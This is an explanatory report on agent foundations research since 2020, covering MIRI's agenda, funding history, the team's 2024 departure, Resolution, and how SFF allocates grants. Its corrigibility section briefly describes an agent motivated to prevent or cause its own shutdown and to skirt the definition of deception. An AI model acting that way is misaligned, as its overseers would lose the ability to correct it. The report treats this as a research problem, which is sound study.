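# Funding, training and institutions for agent foundations research since 2020

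## What is agent foundations research, and who did it up to 2020?

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of agents. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that serve some goal, such as a person, a chess program, or perhaps a company. Researchers ask how an ideal agent would reason and decide, what it means for a thing to have a goal, and how people could build a very capable agent that does what they intend. Most of them took up the subject because they expect AI systems to surpass human abilities and want a theory of such systems before anyone builds them. Until about 2020, most full-time researchers in the field worked for one nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California.

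The name "agent foundations" comes from a research agenda by two MIRI researchers, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They argued that testing alone cannot show that a very capable system is safe. In one of their examples, an evolutionary search program was given the task of designing an oscillator. It turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers, a solution it would never have found on a simulated board. Soares and Fallenstein held that designers need an exact statement of the problem a system is meant to solve in order to trust it outside the laboratory.

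Soares and Fallenstein took chess as their model for this. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described chess as a search through a branching tree of moves, an idea Poe had missed. No computer can search the whole tree, but Shannon's description explains what practical chess programs are approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of intelligence in general.

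### Three sample problems

Most mathematical models of learning put the learner outside the thing it learns about. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 model, an idealised predictor receives a stream of bits and predicts the next one by considering every program that could be producing the stream, favouring simpler programs. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it models, so it should consider only worlds that contain it. Soares and Fallenstein asked what the set of such worlds is, how to rank them by simplicity and how to score a predictor that runs inside one of them. Decisions raise a related problem because a deterministic program will take exactly one action, and it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it took another. MIRI researchers later grouped these problems under the name "embedded agency".

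Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. Imagine a box containing an elaborate machine of ramps and levers that takes in a ball and drops it out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about which machine is in the box well, but it assumes that anyone who knows the machine exactly also knows where the ball will come out. Real reasoners can have the full blueprint and still lack the time to work that out. They need a principled way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements they have not yet proved or refuted. MIRI researchers produced one in 2016, called logical induction. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes it as a hint at how such reasoning works rather than a full answer.

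Corrigibility means that an agent accepts correction from the people who built it. In the usual toy version, the designer wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, and that doesn't try to cause or prevent the press. If the agent gains more by finishing its task than by shutting down, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, but if the designer makes shutdown worth more, the agent has a reason to press the button itself. Soares and Fallenstein argued that a penalty for deceiving the operators does not remove the problem, because the agent still has a motive to resist and can look for behaviour that falls just outside the definition of deception.

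### Narrow and broad senses

People use the term "agent foundations" in two ways. In the narrow sense, it means work on the problems MIRI set, such as reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner, logical uncertainty, decision theory and corrigibility. This work includes logical induction and Cartesian frames, a framework that MIRI's Scott Garrabrant published in 2020, in which the boundary between an agent and its environment is derived rather than assumed. Even this narrow sense is imprecise. According to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, the term originally covered all of MIRI's research, including the problem of specifying human values, although MIRI seems to have concentrated on reasoning and decision-making.

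In the broad sense, agent foundations is any mathematical research into what agents are and how they arise, whatever field it began in. This includes Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a formal model of an ideal agent from 2000, which predates MIRI's agenda by more than a decade. It also includes work from neighbouring sciences, such as singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that some researchers use to study how neural networks change as they train, and computational mechanics, a branch of physics concerned with the smallest model able to predict a process. Dovetail, a present-day research group, works on agent foundations in this broad sense. Its *Our research agenda* describes results from other fields that the group hopes to reinterpret or extend as results about agents.

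Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents that learn with limited computation. It applies tools from outside MIRI's tradition to several of MIRI's original problems, and Kosoy was a MIRI research associate for years.

Any count of the people or money in agent foundations therefore depends on how broadly the term is defined. In 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, on systems built with machine learning, and planned to spend about half its time on it. A narrow count for that year includes roughly half of MIRI's research effort, while a broad count also includes academics who studied AIXI and perhaps some of MIRI's work on the second agenda.

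### Why the work is hard to fund

The research is cheap, but it is hard to give donors grounds to pay for it. It needs no laboratory, and MIRI (2013) put the cost of a small research workshop at about $5,000.

Researchers in agent foundations run few experiments, so they can seldom show donors a system that works better than last year's. Soares said in 2018 that people had to judge MIRI's progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He also knew of no AI venue that would welcome a paper whose main point was that its authors had become less confused. MIRI (2019) told its donors that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research. Funders may not wait that long. Open Philanthropy, the large philanthropic funder that became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, warned in 2016 that it was unlikely to renew its support for MIRI beyond two or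 three years without a stronger case for the research.

The field also has too few people who can judge its work. In 2013, MIRI's leaders hoped that mathematics would ease this problem, since any mathematician with the right background can quickly understand a precisely stated question. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on one of their drafts within hours of its posting. But checking a proof does not show whether the theorem will make a future AI system safer, which is what donors care about.

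Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI shows how much effort it could take to evaluate this research. MIRI chose five recent results, four of which had been written up. Four technical advisors shared the detailed reviews of those four, and Open Philanthropy commissioned further reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. One paper had only one outside reviewer because so few people had the background to assess it. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda alone. After the review, the staff still wrote that they were not confident they fully understood the research.

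MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have enough time for discussion. If MIRI was right, a lukewarm review carried little information. But a funder could hear the same explanation from a group making no progress.

### MIRI from 2013 to 2020

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder, did the early research, but by 2006 most of the organisation's effort went into outreach, including an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In early 2013 it changed its name, handed over the conference and shifted its focus to mathematical research. Its leaders reasoned that institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, which had more prestige, could do the outreach.

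The table shows how MIRI grew. The spending figures come from tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, and the staff figures from MIRI's reviews and fundraising appeals. The staff figures for 2017 and 2018 are inferred from later hiring totals, and the later staff figures include engineers.

| Year | Spending | Research staff | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $0.70 million | 1 | Turn from outreach to mathematics |
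| 2014 | $0.95 million | 3 | Agent foundations agenda |
| 2015 | $1.65 million | 6 | Four new researchers |
| 2016 | $1.76 million | no figure | Logical induction; machine learning agenda |
| 2017 | $2.12 million | about 11 | Start of engineering-heavy research |
| 2018 | $3.66 million | about 13 | Policy of keeping most results private |
| 2019 | $6.05 million | 19 | Eight recruiting workshops |
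| 2020 | $7.72 million | 20 (February) | Loss of hope in the 2017 directions |

MIRI held workshops before it hired more researchers. Five workshops in 2013 drew 35 researchers, of whom 15 had a doctorate and only three held a faculty post at assistant professor level or higher (MIRI, *2013 in Review*). MIRI ended the year with five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Soares and Fallenstein joined as full-time research fellows in April 2014 (MIRI, *2014 Review*, 2015). Soares had prepared for his first workshop by working through textbooks from a reading list on MIRI's website, and in 2015 he moved from research to running the organisation. The research team still grew from three people to six that year (MIRI, *2016 in Review*, 2017). MIRI dropped its 2016 machine learning agenda when two of its researchers, Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, left.

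MIRI made a larger change in 2017, when it announced new research directions and a plan to hire about ten research staff in two years, most of them software engineers (MIRI 2017). Soares explained that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by finding a rather unusual kind of mathematician, whereas good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new projects. These involved writing software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test ideas about reasoning. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment by which today's neural networks learn) that would be transparent and easy to direct from the start.

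MIRI kept most of this work private under a policy that Soares called "nondisclosed-by-default", releasing results only when someone explicitly decided to. He mainly worried that an insight into how to steer AI systems might also help others build more powerful ones. He also reported that researchers thought more freely in private, and he saw little use in explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders. He expected the policy to hurt recruitment and to make it harder for donors to tell whether the work deserved their money. MIRI could accept these drawbacks because its finances had improved. Its 2017 fundraiser brought in $2.5 million, including matching funds, and Open Philanthropy was aiming to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget.

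Agent foundations research in the narrow sense continued alongside the engineering, but MIRI was hiring for it much more slowly (MIRI 2018). MIRI spent about $24.6 million from 2013 to 2020, about 70 percent of it in the last three years, when the private research was its largest focus. Its filings do not separate the two kinds of work, so the table's $7.7 million for 2020 is an upper limit on what MIRI spent on narrow-sense agent foundations that year. The true figure was probably well below that.

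A handful of people produced the theory published in 2020. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) singled out Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. In the same update, Soares wrote that MIRI's main private project had "largely failed", referring to its 2017 research directions rather than its 2014 agenda. However, MIRI (2024) dates the start of its wider retreat from alignment research to the same months. Open Philanthropy provided $4.38 million, roughly two thirds of the support MIRI reported for 2020. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes donors' money on the advice of several recommenders, gave another $903,000, followed by a further award of $563,000 at the end of the year.

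### How researchers get paid without a permanent post

Theorists without a salaried job at a university or a place like MIRI depend on other arrangements, such as personal grants, fiscal sponsorship and fellowships. A personal grant goes to one named researcher, who works independently on an agreed project for an agreed time. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers money for a group that is not itself a charity. MIRI did something similar for AI Impacts, an independent research group, by housing it and holding funds earmarked for it. A fellowship pays someone for a fixed period of research under a mentor. An organisation can also use one to get to know possible recruits, as MIRI did with its summer fellows programme for mathematicians.

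## Why did MIRI stop this research, and where did its researchers go?

MIRI stopped in two steps. In December 2020 its leaders gave up on the engineering-heavy programme they had started in 2017, but agent foundations research continued. In June 2024 the agent foundations team left MIRI because Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer expected its work to produce significant results in time. Three of its researchers, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, reunited in 2026 at a new nonprofit called Resolution.

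### The end of the 2017 programme

One reason Soares gave in MIRI's December 2020 strategy statement was that the programme was moving too slowly, given how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. AGI is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people. Alignment researchers were "working under a deadline", he wrote, so they should drop a slow project and try another.

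Soares could not tell why the programme had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might be too hard, or the theory behind it might be wrong. He and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory. The failure is therefore weak evidence against that theory and even weaker evidence against agent foundations, which was a separate line of work.

Some of the programme's staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the research, and others turned to new experiments. MIRI still expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. Its leaders were considering whether to host a wider range of research projects, commit to a new approach or reuse ideas from the old one. They did not list policy work among these options.

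Meanwhile Demski, one of the agent foundations theorists, had a productive 2020. The work he highlighted from that year included a new argument against causal decision theory, the view that an agent should consider only what its action would cause. He argued that a bookmaker could offer such an agent a series of bets that would guarantee it a loss.

### Three years without a main programme

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI's leaders looked for a better plan, wrote up their view of AI risk and discussed it with other researchers. They continued to support agent foundations and what was left of the 2017 programme on a smaller scale. MIRI kept the agent foundations team the same size. Its total spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022.

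MIRI's theorists followed their own directions in these years, while its leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, knew of no research direction that they wanted to work on themselves or make MIRI's focus. MIRI's staff said the organisation would commit all its resources to a really promising idea if one appeared. Agent foundations evidently did not meet that standard, although MIRI continued to fund it.

### The January 2024 strategy

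In January 2024, Malo Bourgon published a new strategy for MIRI, which had announced his appointment as chief executive the previous October. MIRI would try to bring about an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people, explain the danger to a broad audience, and continue some research. Bourgon expected policy and communications to take priority over research from then on.

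He gave two reasons. First, MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. Second, they had become more hopeful about persuading people. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had also signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI, Senator Chuck Schumer opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

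Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. This argument for switching to policy holds even if agent foundations research has some value, as long as a year of MIRI's effort does more good in policy than in theory.

One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote to the strategy. She thought that MIRI's advantage in the medium to long term lay in research, and that it should hire more people for experimental work. She wanted the research to support regulation, for example through safety standards, and suggested that MIRI's experience with agent foundations could help it produce theoretical frameworks for this.

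### The team's departure

In January 2024, Bourgon wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment research and expanding the research team to explain its results better. Five months later, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers.

According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within the organisation. As AI advanced, they became "pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's senior leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funds and MIRI as its fiscal sponsor, similar to MIRI's arrangement with AI Impacts. They decided that parting ways "made the most sense", but did not publicly explain why they rejected the alternatives.

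The leaders objected to the pace of the research, not its quality. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" in the same announcement, and in late 2025 one employee, speaking personally, still counted the team among MIRI's clear successes. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median respondent expected AGI in nine years. MIRI published logical induction in 2016 and Cartesian frames in 2020. If comparable results came about every four years, the team could expect roughly two more in those nine years, and someone would still have to turn them into methods for building safe systems.

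Lack of money doesn't explain the decision either. MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. Fiscal sponsorship would have cost it less than paying salaries, since other donors would have paid for the research.

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), written a little over a month after he left, Demski wrote that he thought secrecy had slowed the work considerably, because researchers got less feedback from others. He also described a "somewhat burned-out feeling" about secret research. People at MIRI had assumed that something would happen if they came up with a good enough idea, but he never learned what.

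Soares had argued the opposite in 2018, saying that people think more freely in private. In 2020 MIRI also withheld most of its research outside the 2017 programme by default, although much of the agent foundations work appeared in public. If Demski is right, MIRI's own secrecy caused some of the slowness that its leaders later held against the research. He offered this as an impression, and nobody has directly compared working in private with working in public.

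### Who will use the time a pause would buy?

Some readers of the June 2024 announcement thought MIRI's decision conflicted with its new goal. A pause in AI development is valuable because people can use the extra time, and one obvious use is to work out how to make advanced AI safe. One reader asked why MIRI would not at least act as fiscal sponsor for research on problems it believes someone has to solve. Another described the benefit of a pause as its length multiplied by the rate of useful discoveries. On this view, a year's delay achieves very little if nobody makes progress on alignment during it.

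A MIRI staff member replied that the organization's leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the staff member thought it was good that the research existed. MIRI was still sponsoring other alignment research and was open to more, including projects that would be useful only if a pause happened. This explains MIRI's priorities, but not who should develop the theory that people would have time to use during a pause.

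In a footnote to its January strategy, MIRI reported Soares and Yudkowsky's view that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of cognitive ability. They would rather see work on enhancing human intelligence first, for instance by uploading (running a detailed emulation of a human brain on a computer), and then have the enhanced people solve alignment. The reader who asked about fiscal sponsorship had anticipated this argument and said that the enhanced people should inherit as much earlier work as possible.

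If a pause lasts indefinitely, people can build a research field from nothing after it begins, but a short or fragile pause requires trained researchers at the start. A reader of the January strategy had made the same kind of argument about uploading. The argument applies fairly strongly to agent foundations, because MIRI had needed years to assemble a small team and Soares had said that suitable mathematicians were hard to find.

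Some people outside MIRI supported the departure. One had drafted an open letter against it, but after talking to the team concluded that the researchers would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money and set their agenda without depending on leaders who had little hope for their work. Another commenter pointed out that funders who disagreed with MIRI's politics might still pay for the mathematics. Both arguments assumed that the team would find a new home, which it did not have in June 2024.

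### What MIRI still does

In December 2024, MIRI gave a broader reason, saying that alignment research, both at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It had been scaling back such research since late 2020, so by this account the agent foundations team's departure was the end of a long withdrawal rather than a judgment on that team in particular.

MIRI has continued to do a small amount of technical work. Gretta Duleba, who had managed MIRI's communications until early 2026, wrote that year in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that MIRI "never stopped doing technical alignment research", although it had become a much smaller part of its work. She added that nobody at MIRI wants to halt AI research forever, so the world will eventually need a technical solution. At the end of 2025, MIRI's two main teams worked on communications and governance, and it supported only a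 little alignment research in-house.

In December 2024 MIRI told donors that it could not predict how many of those who had funded its research would also fund its policy work. Its leaders also saw reason for optimism, because "we shouldn't build it" is a much simpler case to make than the one for decision theory.

In 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser since 2019. It raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds, against a target of $6 million. This was still the most it had ever raised in one campaign, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Many of MIRI's earlier supporters had accepted its new strategy, since returning donors provided 62 percent of the individual donations. Two large gifts early in 2026 helped to roughly triple its reserves. MIRI planned to hire staff and pursue more ambitious projects, but did not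 announce any return to agent foundations.

### Independent work, 2024 to 2026

Demski spent much of the first half of 2024 on the discussions that led to the researchers' departure. He later spent time applying for grants and looking for jobs. A month after his last day, he had no funding. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue with roughly the same research, so he decided to stop worrying about money for a while and return to that work.

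His main topic was what he called tiling agents. Suppose an AI system can rewrite itself or build a successor, and has a property that makes it safe, such as accepting correction. The question is when it will choose to pass that property on. The difficulty is trust rather than copying, because the successor may be more intelligent than the system, which therefore cannot predict the successor's behaviour in detail. People face a similar problem when they decide whether to trust an AI system, and Demski hoped that the same theory would cover both cases.

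Demski opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters pay someone a regular sum. He did not expect it to become his main income, but he liked the idea of working for people who valued his research without having to keep justifying it in grant applications. A commenter warned that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest payment level to earn a salary. That level was at one point $50 a month, so earning $100,000 a year would have taken about 167 people. Other readers urged him to offer higher levels, and someone soon signed up to pay $500.

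Small donations of this kind suit a researcher with a loyal readership, but few theorists have enough readers to live on them. Demski later also became a mentor for MATS, a fellowship programme for people entering alignment research. The MATS page *Abram Demski* lists him as an independent researcher whose recent work is about when people can justifiably trust AI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* includes $593,000 from the donor Jaan Tallinn for the "Eisenstat Research Program". Half was to go through Ashgro, a charity that receives money for several such projects, and half through MIRI. MIRI was due to receive this money for one former member a year after it had decided against fiscal sponsorship for the whole team.

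Bourgon and Soares, two of MIRI's leaders, were among the six people who evaluated applications in the main part of that funding round. The group was willing to support agent foundations with money that was not MIRI's, and it recommended $251,000 of Eisenstat's total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did not publish individual opinions, so the figure does not show what Bourgon or Soares thought of the research.

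Supporters of the former team also set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) to try to bring the researchers into one organization. AFFINE applied to the fund on behalf of several people who had left MIRI, but it received relatively little at first, and the researchers mostly kept applying for money separately. In the 2025 round, the fund recommended $165,000 for AFFINE's technical research and $79,000 for its work on algorithm design, together less than half of Eisenstat's grant.

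### Together again at Resolution

The team found an employer, Resolution, in 2026. Resolution began that June under the name Sequent, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Its founders think experiments at AI companies are unlikely to give anyone good reason to be confident in a superintelligent system before training it. Resolution therefore pursues a range of theoretical and experimental projects, any of which might fail, and invests heavily in using AI to speed them up.

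In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen announced that he would work at Resolution with Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They intend to continue "in the spirit of the MIRI Agent Foundations team". Their first projects are about how minds form concepts, when one agent can trust another or regard it as legitimate, and whether game theory could have better foundations. They plan to recruit experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later.

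Coefficient Giving initially funds all of this. It has committed $108 million to Resolution and will add up to $52 million depending on hiring and the need for computing power. The same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, was MIRI's main supporter in 2020. Resolution promised salaries "well above nonprofit and academic norms" in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, though without the valuable shares that leading AI companies can offer. Two years earlier, Demski was asking readers for monthly donations.

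Gillen agrees with MIRI's leaders on the point that led to the team's departure. He thinks the team's research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he generally ranks efforts to delay superintelligence above technical safety work. But he sees value in adding to the knowledge that alignment will require, and he wants the team to be curious about questions that philosophers, economists and mathematicians have long studied.

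Gillen had doubts about joining Resolution because research on automating alignment might also help people build more capable AI, which would leave less time for the theory. His best guess is that Resolution will use existing systems and avoid work that improves their general abilities. Still, he wrote that by joining, the team was not endorsing everything else the organisation does.

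## How did private donors' judgement of the work change?

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14.6 million in four grants between 2016 and 2020, although Open Philanthropy's staff doubted the value of MIRI's research throughout. After 2020, many theorists relied on much smaller grants, a large share of them from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2026 Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that now employs several of MIRI's former theorists.

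### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy concluded from its 2016 review that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on agent foundations. It also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it could fund.

The four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. (Olah and Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.) The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. The reviewers found most of the results technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce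 in one to three years. The clearest exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on systems that reason about computations like their own. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it.

The comparison with a graduate student may understate MIRI's best work. Open Philanthropy had asked for results by newer staff because it wanted to know what one more hire would add, and it preferred to avoid papers Christiano might have worked on. That is a sensible question for a donor, but the answer doesn't measure the quality of the research as a whole.

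The staff thought they could defend any grant from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The higher figure would have paid for four to six more researchers and ended MIRI's need to raise money. The staff settled on $500,000 for one year to signal that they saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse its plans. It was still the largest grant MIRI had received, according to MIRI (2016).

Much of the case for the grant had little to do with the theorems. MIRI had written about the problem of giving AI systems the right goals as early as 2001, when few others did, and the advisers agreed that it deserved some support for this. It had also helped other researchers and projects get started. Part of the money was a "participation grant" for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. The funder's staff also allowed that the other advisers might be missing something, because Christiano,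 who had thought about the subject for longer than they had, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

### Larger grants, similar doubts

Open Philanthropy renewed its support a year later at two and a half times the annual rate. The main reason, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding. Logical induction had been among the five results in 2016, but no outside reviewer saw it then because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality. By 2017, Open Philanthropy had also made several other grants in AI safety, so its staff worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

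After the new review, the advisers' opinions on balance still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. But it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable, and a donor can fund research for that reason even while expecting it to fail.

| Year | Grant to MIRI | Per year | Open Philanthropy's stated view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | $0.50 million | Limited progress, and less promising than other research |
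| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | $1.25 million | Still sceptical, with a better case for a small chance of great value |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | $1.33 million | Much the same pros and cons |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | $3.85 million | Much the same pros and cons |

The grant periods overlap because the 2019 grant came on top of the 2017 one. A committee set the size of the last two grants by combining its members' judgements. The committee dealt with support for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) lists research, a summer fellows programme and workshops for computer scientists among the planned activities. Open Philanthropy explains the 2020 grant in only a few sentences and refers readers to its earlier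 write-ups for the pros and cons.

The growth in Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI is weak evidence of what it thought of agent foundations, because the grants funded MIRI as a whole. From 2017, MIRI's largest project was the engineering-heavy programme that it gave up in 2020. The longest public assessment of the theory came with the smallest grant and was also the least favourable.

The 2020 grant made MIRI heavily dependent on one funder. Together with money left over from 2019, it covered roughly 60 percent of the budget that MIRI (2020) predicted for the next two years. About $1.46 million of the grant was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later dropped its partnership with Delo, and other donors provided that money instead. MIRI (2020) also reported $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes mostly small grants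 to individuals and projects.

### Open Philanthropy after 2020

MIRI did not need to replace the 2020 grant when it ran out. According to MIRI (2025), gifts from 2020 and 2021 funded it for so long that it held no fundraiser for six years.

Large donors have supported MIRI's newer work on policy and communications. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, gave MIRI $10 million early in 2026, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. MIRI's agent foundations team had left in 2024, so neither gift is evidence of new confidence in that research.

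In 2024, Open Philanthropy still funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects, according to an analysis in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. It had given MIRI alone an average of $4.38 million a year over 2020 and 2021.

In 2025 Open Philanthropy published a much larger call for proposals, offering roughly $40 million for 21 areas of technical safety research, and more if the applications were good enough, according to Longterm Wiki. Most of the areas involved experiments on existing AI models. One area was the theoretical study of inductive biases, or why training settles on one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. Another was for ambitious new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Agent foundations was not an area of its own, so someone working on decision theory would have had to apply under another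 heading.

The next call was for AI governance and closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving said in its *Request for Proposals* that staff would spend less time on that call and more on finding and filling important gaps themselves. The statement concerned only governance, but in technical research too, the grant to Resolution later that year did far more for agent foundations than an open call had done.

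It is harder to judge how far the grant shows a change of mind. Coefficient Giving could have backed Resolution for its plan to speed up alignment research with AI and accepted the five-person agent foundations team as part of that plan. Still, its staff declined to fund four to six more researchers at MIRI in 2016, and ten years later it is funding a team of about that size.

### FTX's collapse and the donors who remained

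For most of 2022, a new donor, the FTX Future Fund, looked as if it might outspend the others. It was financed mainly by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year. It set aside part of its budget for "regrantors", individuals who could recommend grants largely on their own judgement. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned, many applicants lost money that the fund had promised, and people who had already received grants faced the risk that the bankruptcy estate would ask for the money back.

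The collapse affected MIRI's theorists less than people on personal grants, because MIRI had reserves from 2020 and 2021. MIRI still depended indirectly on cryptocurrency to some extent. It reported that donors with links to cryptocurrency had given substantially in boom years, and thought that a fall in the market might have reduced its income from the 2025 fundraiser.

After FTX failed, Tallinn was the most important private source of small grants to theorists. In 2023 he was the largest funder of both the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that made its recommendations at the same time. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in grants, slightly more than SFF's own process did, and many of its awards went to individuals. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $100,400 for a project called "Jha Agent Foundations Research", $32,500 for "Fox Agency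 Research" and $9,000 for a hackathon on the foundations of agency.

SFF also does something close to regranting by letting trusted individuals, called speculators, approve "Speculation Grants" before the main round. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. Recommenders in the main round may award more, but if they award less, the recipient keeps the full Speculation Grant. James Payor, a researcher formerly at MIRI, received $210,000 from a speculator in 2025, although the main process would have awarded $202,000.

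LTFF also depended partly on Tallinn, whose two programmes awarded it about $760,000 in 2023. LTFF has made grants to Alex Altair, who leads Dovetail, and to Vanessa Kosoy. Other private funders, such as Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation, have supported related theoretical work.

A small group may need many donors. Kosoy and Alex Appel make up the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which pursues the learning-theoretic agenda. It spent about $400,000 in a year, with money from ARIA, the British research agency, and from LTFF, SFF, MIRI and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes. Kosoy also posted an appeal on Manifund, a website where projects seek money from donors and regrantors. The appeal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, was for about a year's funding for a third researcher, and it raised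 nothing.

### How SFF divides its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". In each round, the funders choose four to twelve recommenders to read the applications, according to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. For every application they want to support, each recommender draws a curve showing how much good they think the next dollar would do, given what the applicant already has. The curves can only stay level or fall, because an applicant is expected to spend its first money on whatever matters most.

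A program then takes the recommenders in turn, each time spending a small amount of that person's budget on whichever application their curves rank highest at that moment. Recommenders can see where they disagree, discuss those applications and change their curves before the final run. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders themselves to determine how much money each one controls, and he can change the final amounts.

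For example, suppose recommenders A and B control $100,000 each, and two groups apply, one that does theory and one that tests AI systems. To A, the first dollar for the theory group is worth 10 units, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $100,000. For the testing group, A's value per dollar starts at 6 and falls to zero at $200,000. B values only the testing group.

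At first A gives everything to the theory group, while B gives everything to the testing group. After each has spent about $57,100, the next dollar is worth about 4.3 units to A in either place. From then on A divides its money so that the two values stay equal. If T is the theory group's total and S the testing group's, then at the end T + S = $200,000 and

10 × (1 − T/100,000) = 6 × (1 − S/200,000).

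This gives the theory group about $76,900 and the testing group about $123,100. B's money helps the theory group even though B thinks the group worthless. If A had to spend the whole $100,000 before B gave anything, A would give the theory group only about $53,800, because the testing group would still be short of money.

If each grant instead needed a majority of the committee, B could block the theory group's grant by not voting for it, because a majority of two members is both of them. Adding a third member who agreed with B would not change this. The theory group would get nothing, and the testing group could get the full $200,000, although A thinks its last dollars would achieve almost nothing.

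SFF's real rules differ from the example in two ways. First, budgets need not be equal. If Tallinn trusted B more and gave B $150,000 and A $50,000, the theory group would get all of A's $50,000 but no more. Second, since 2024 SFF has included a simulated recommender whose curves are the average of everyone else's (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). If B values the testing group exactly as A does, the average value of the theory group's first dollar is only 5, so the simulated recommender would fund the testing group first. If it controlled the whole $200,000, the theory group would end up with $62,500. An average still reflects how strongly A feels, unlike a simple vote. The simulated recommender directed about 9 percent of the recommended money in 2024 and about 10 percent in 2025.

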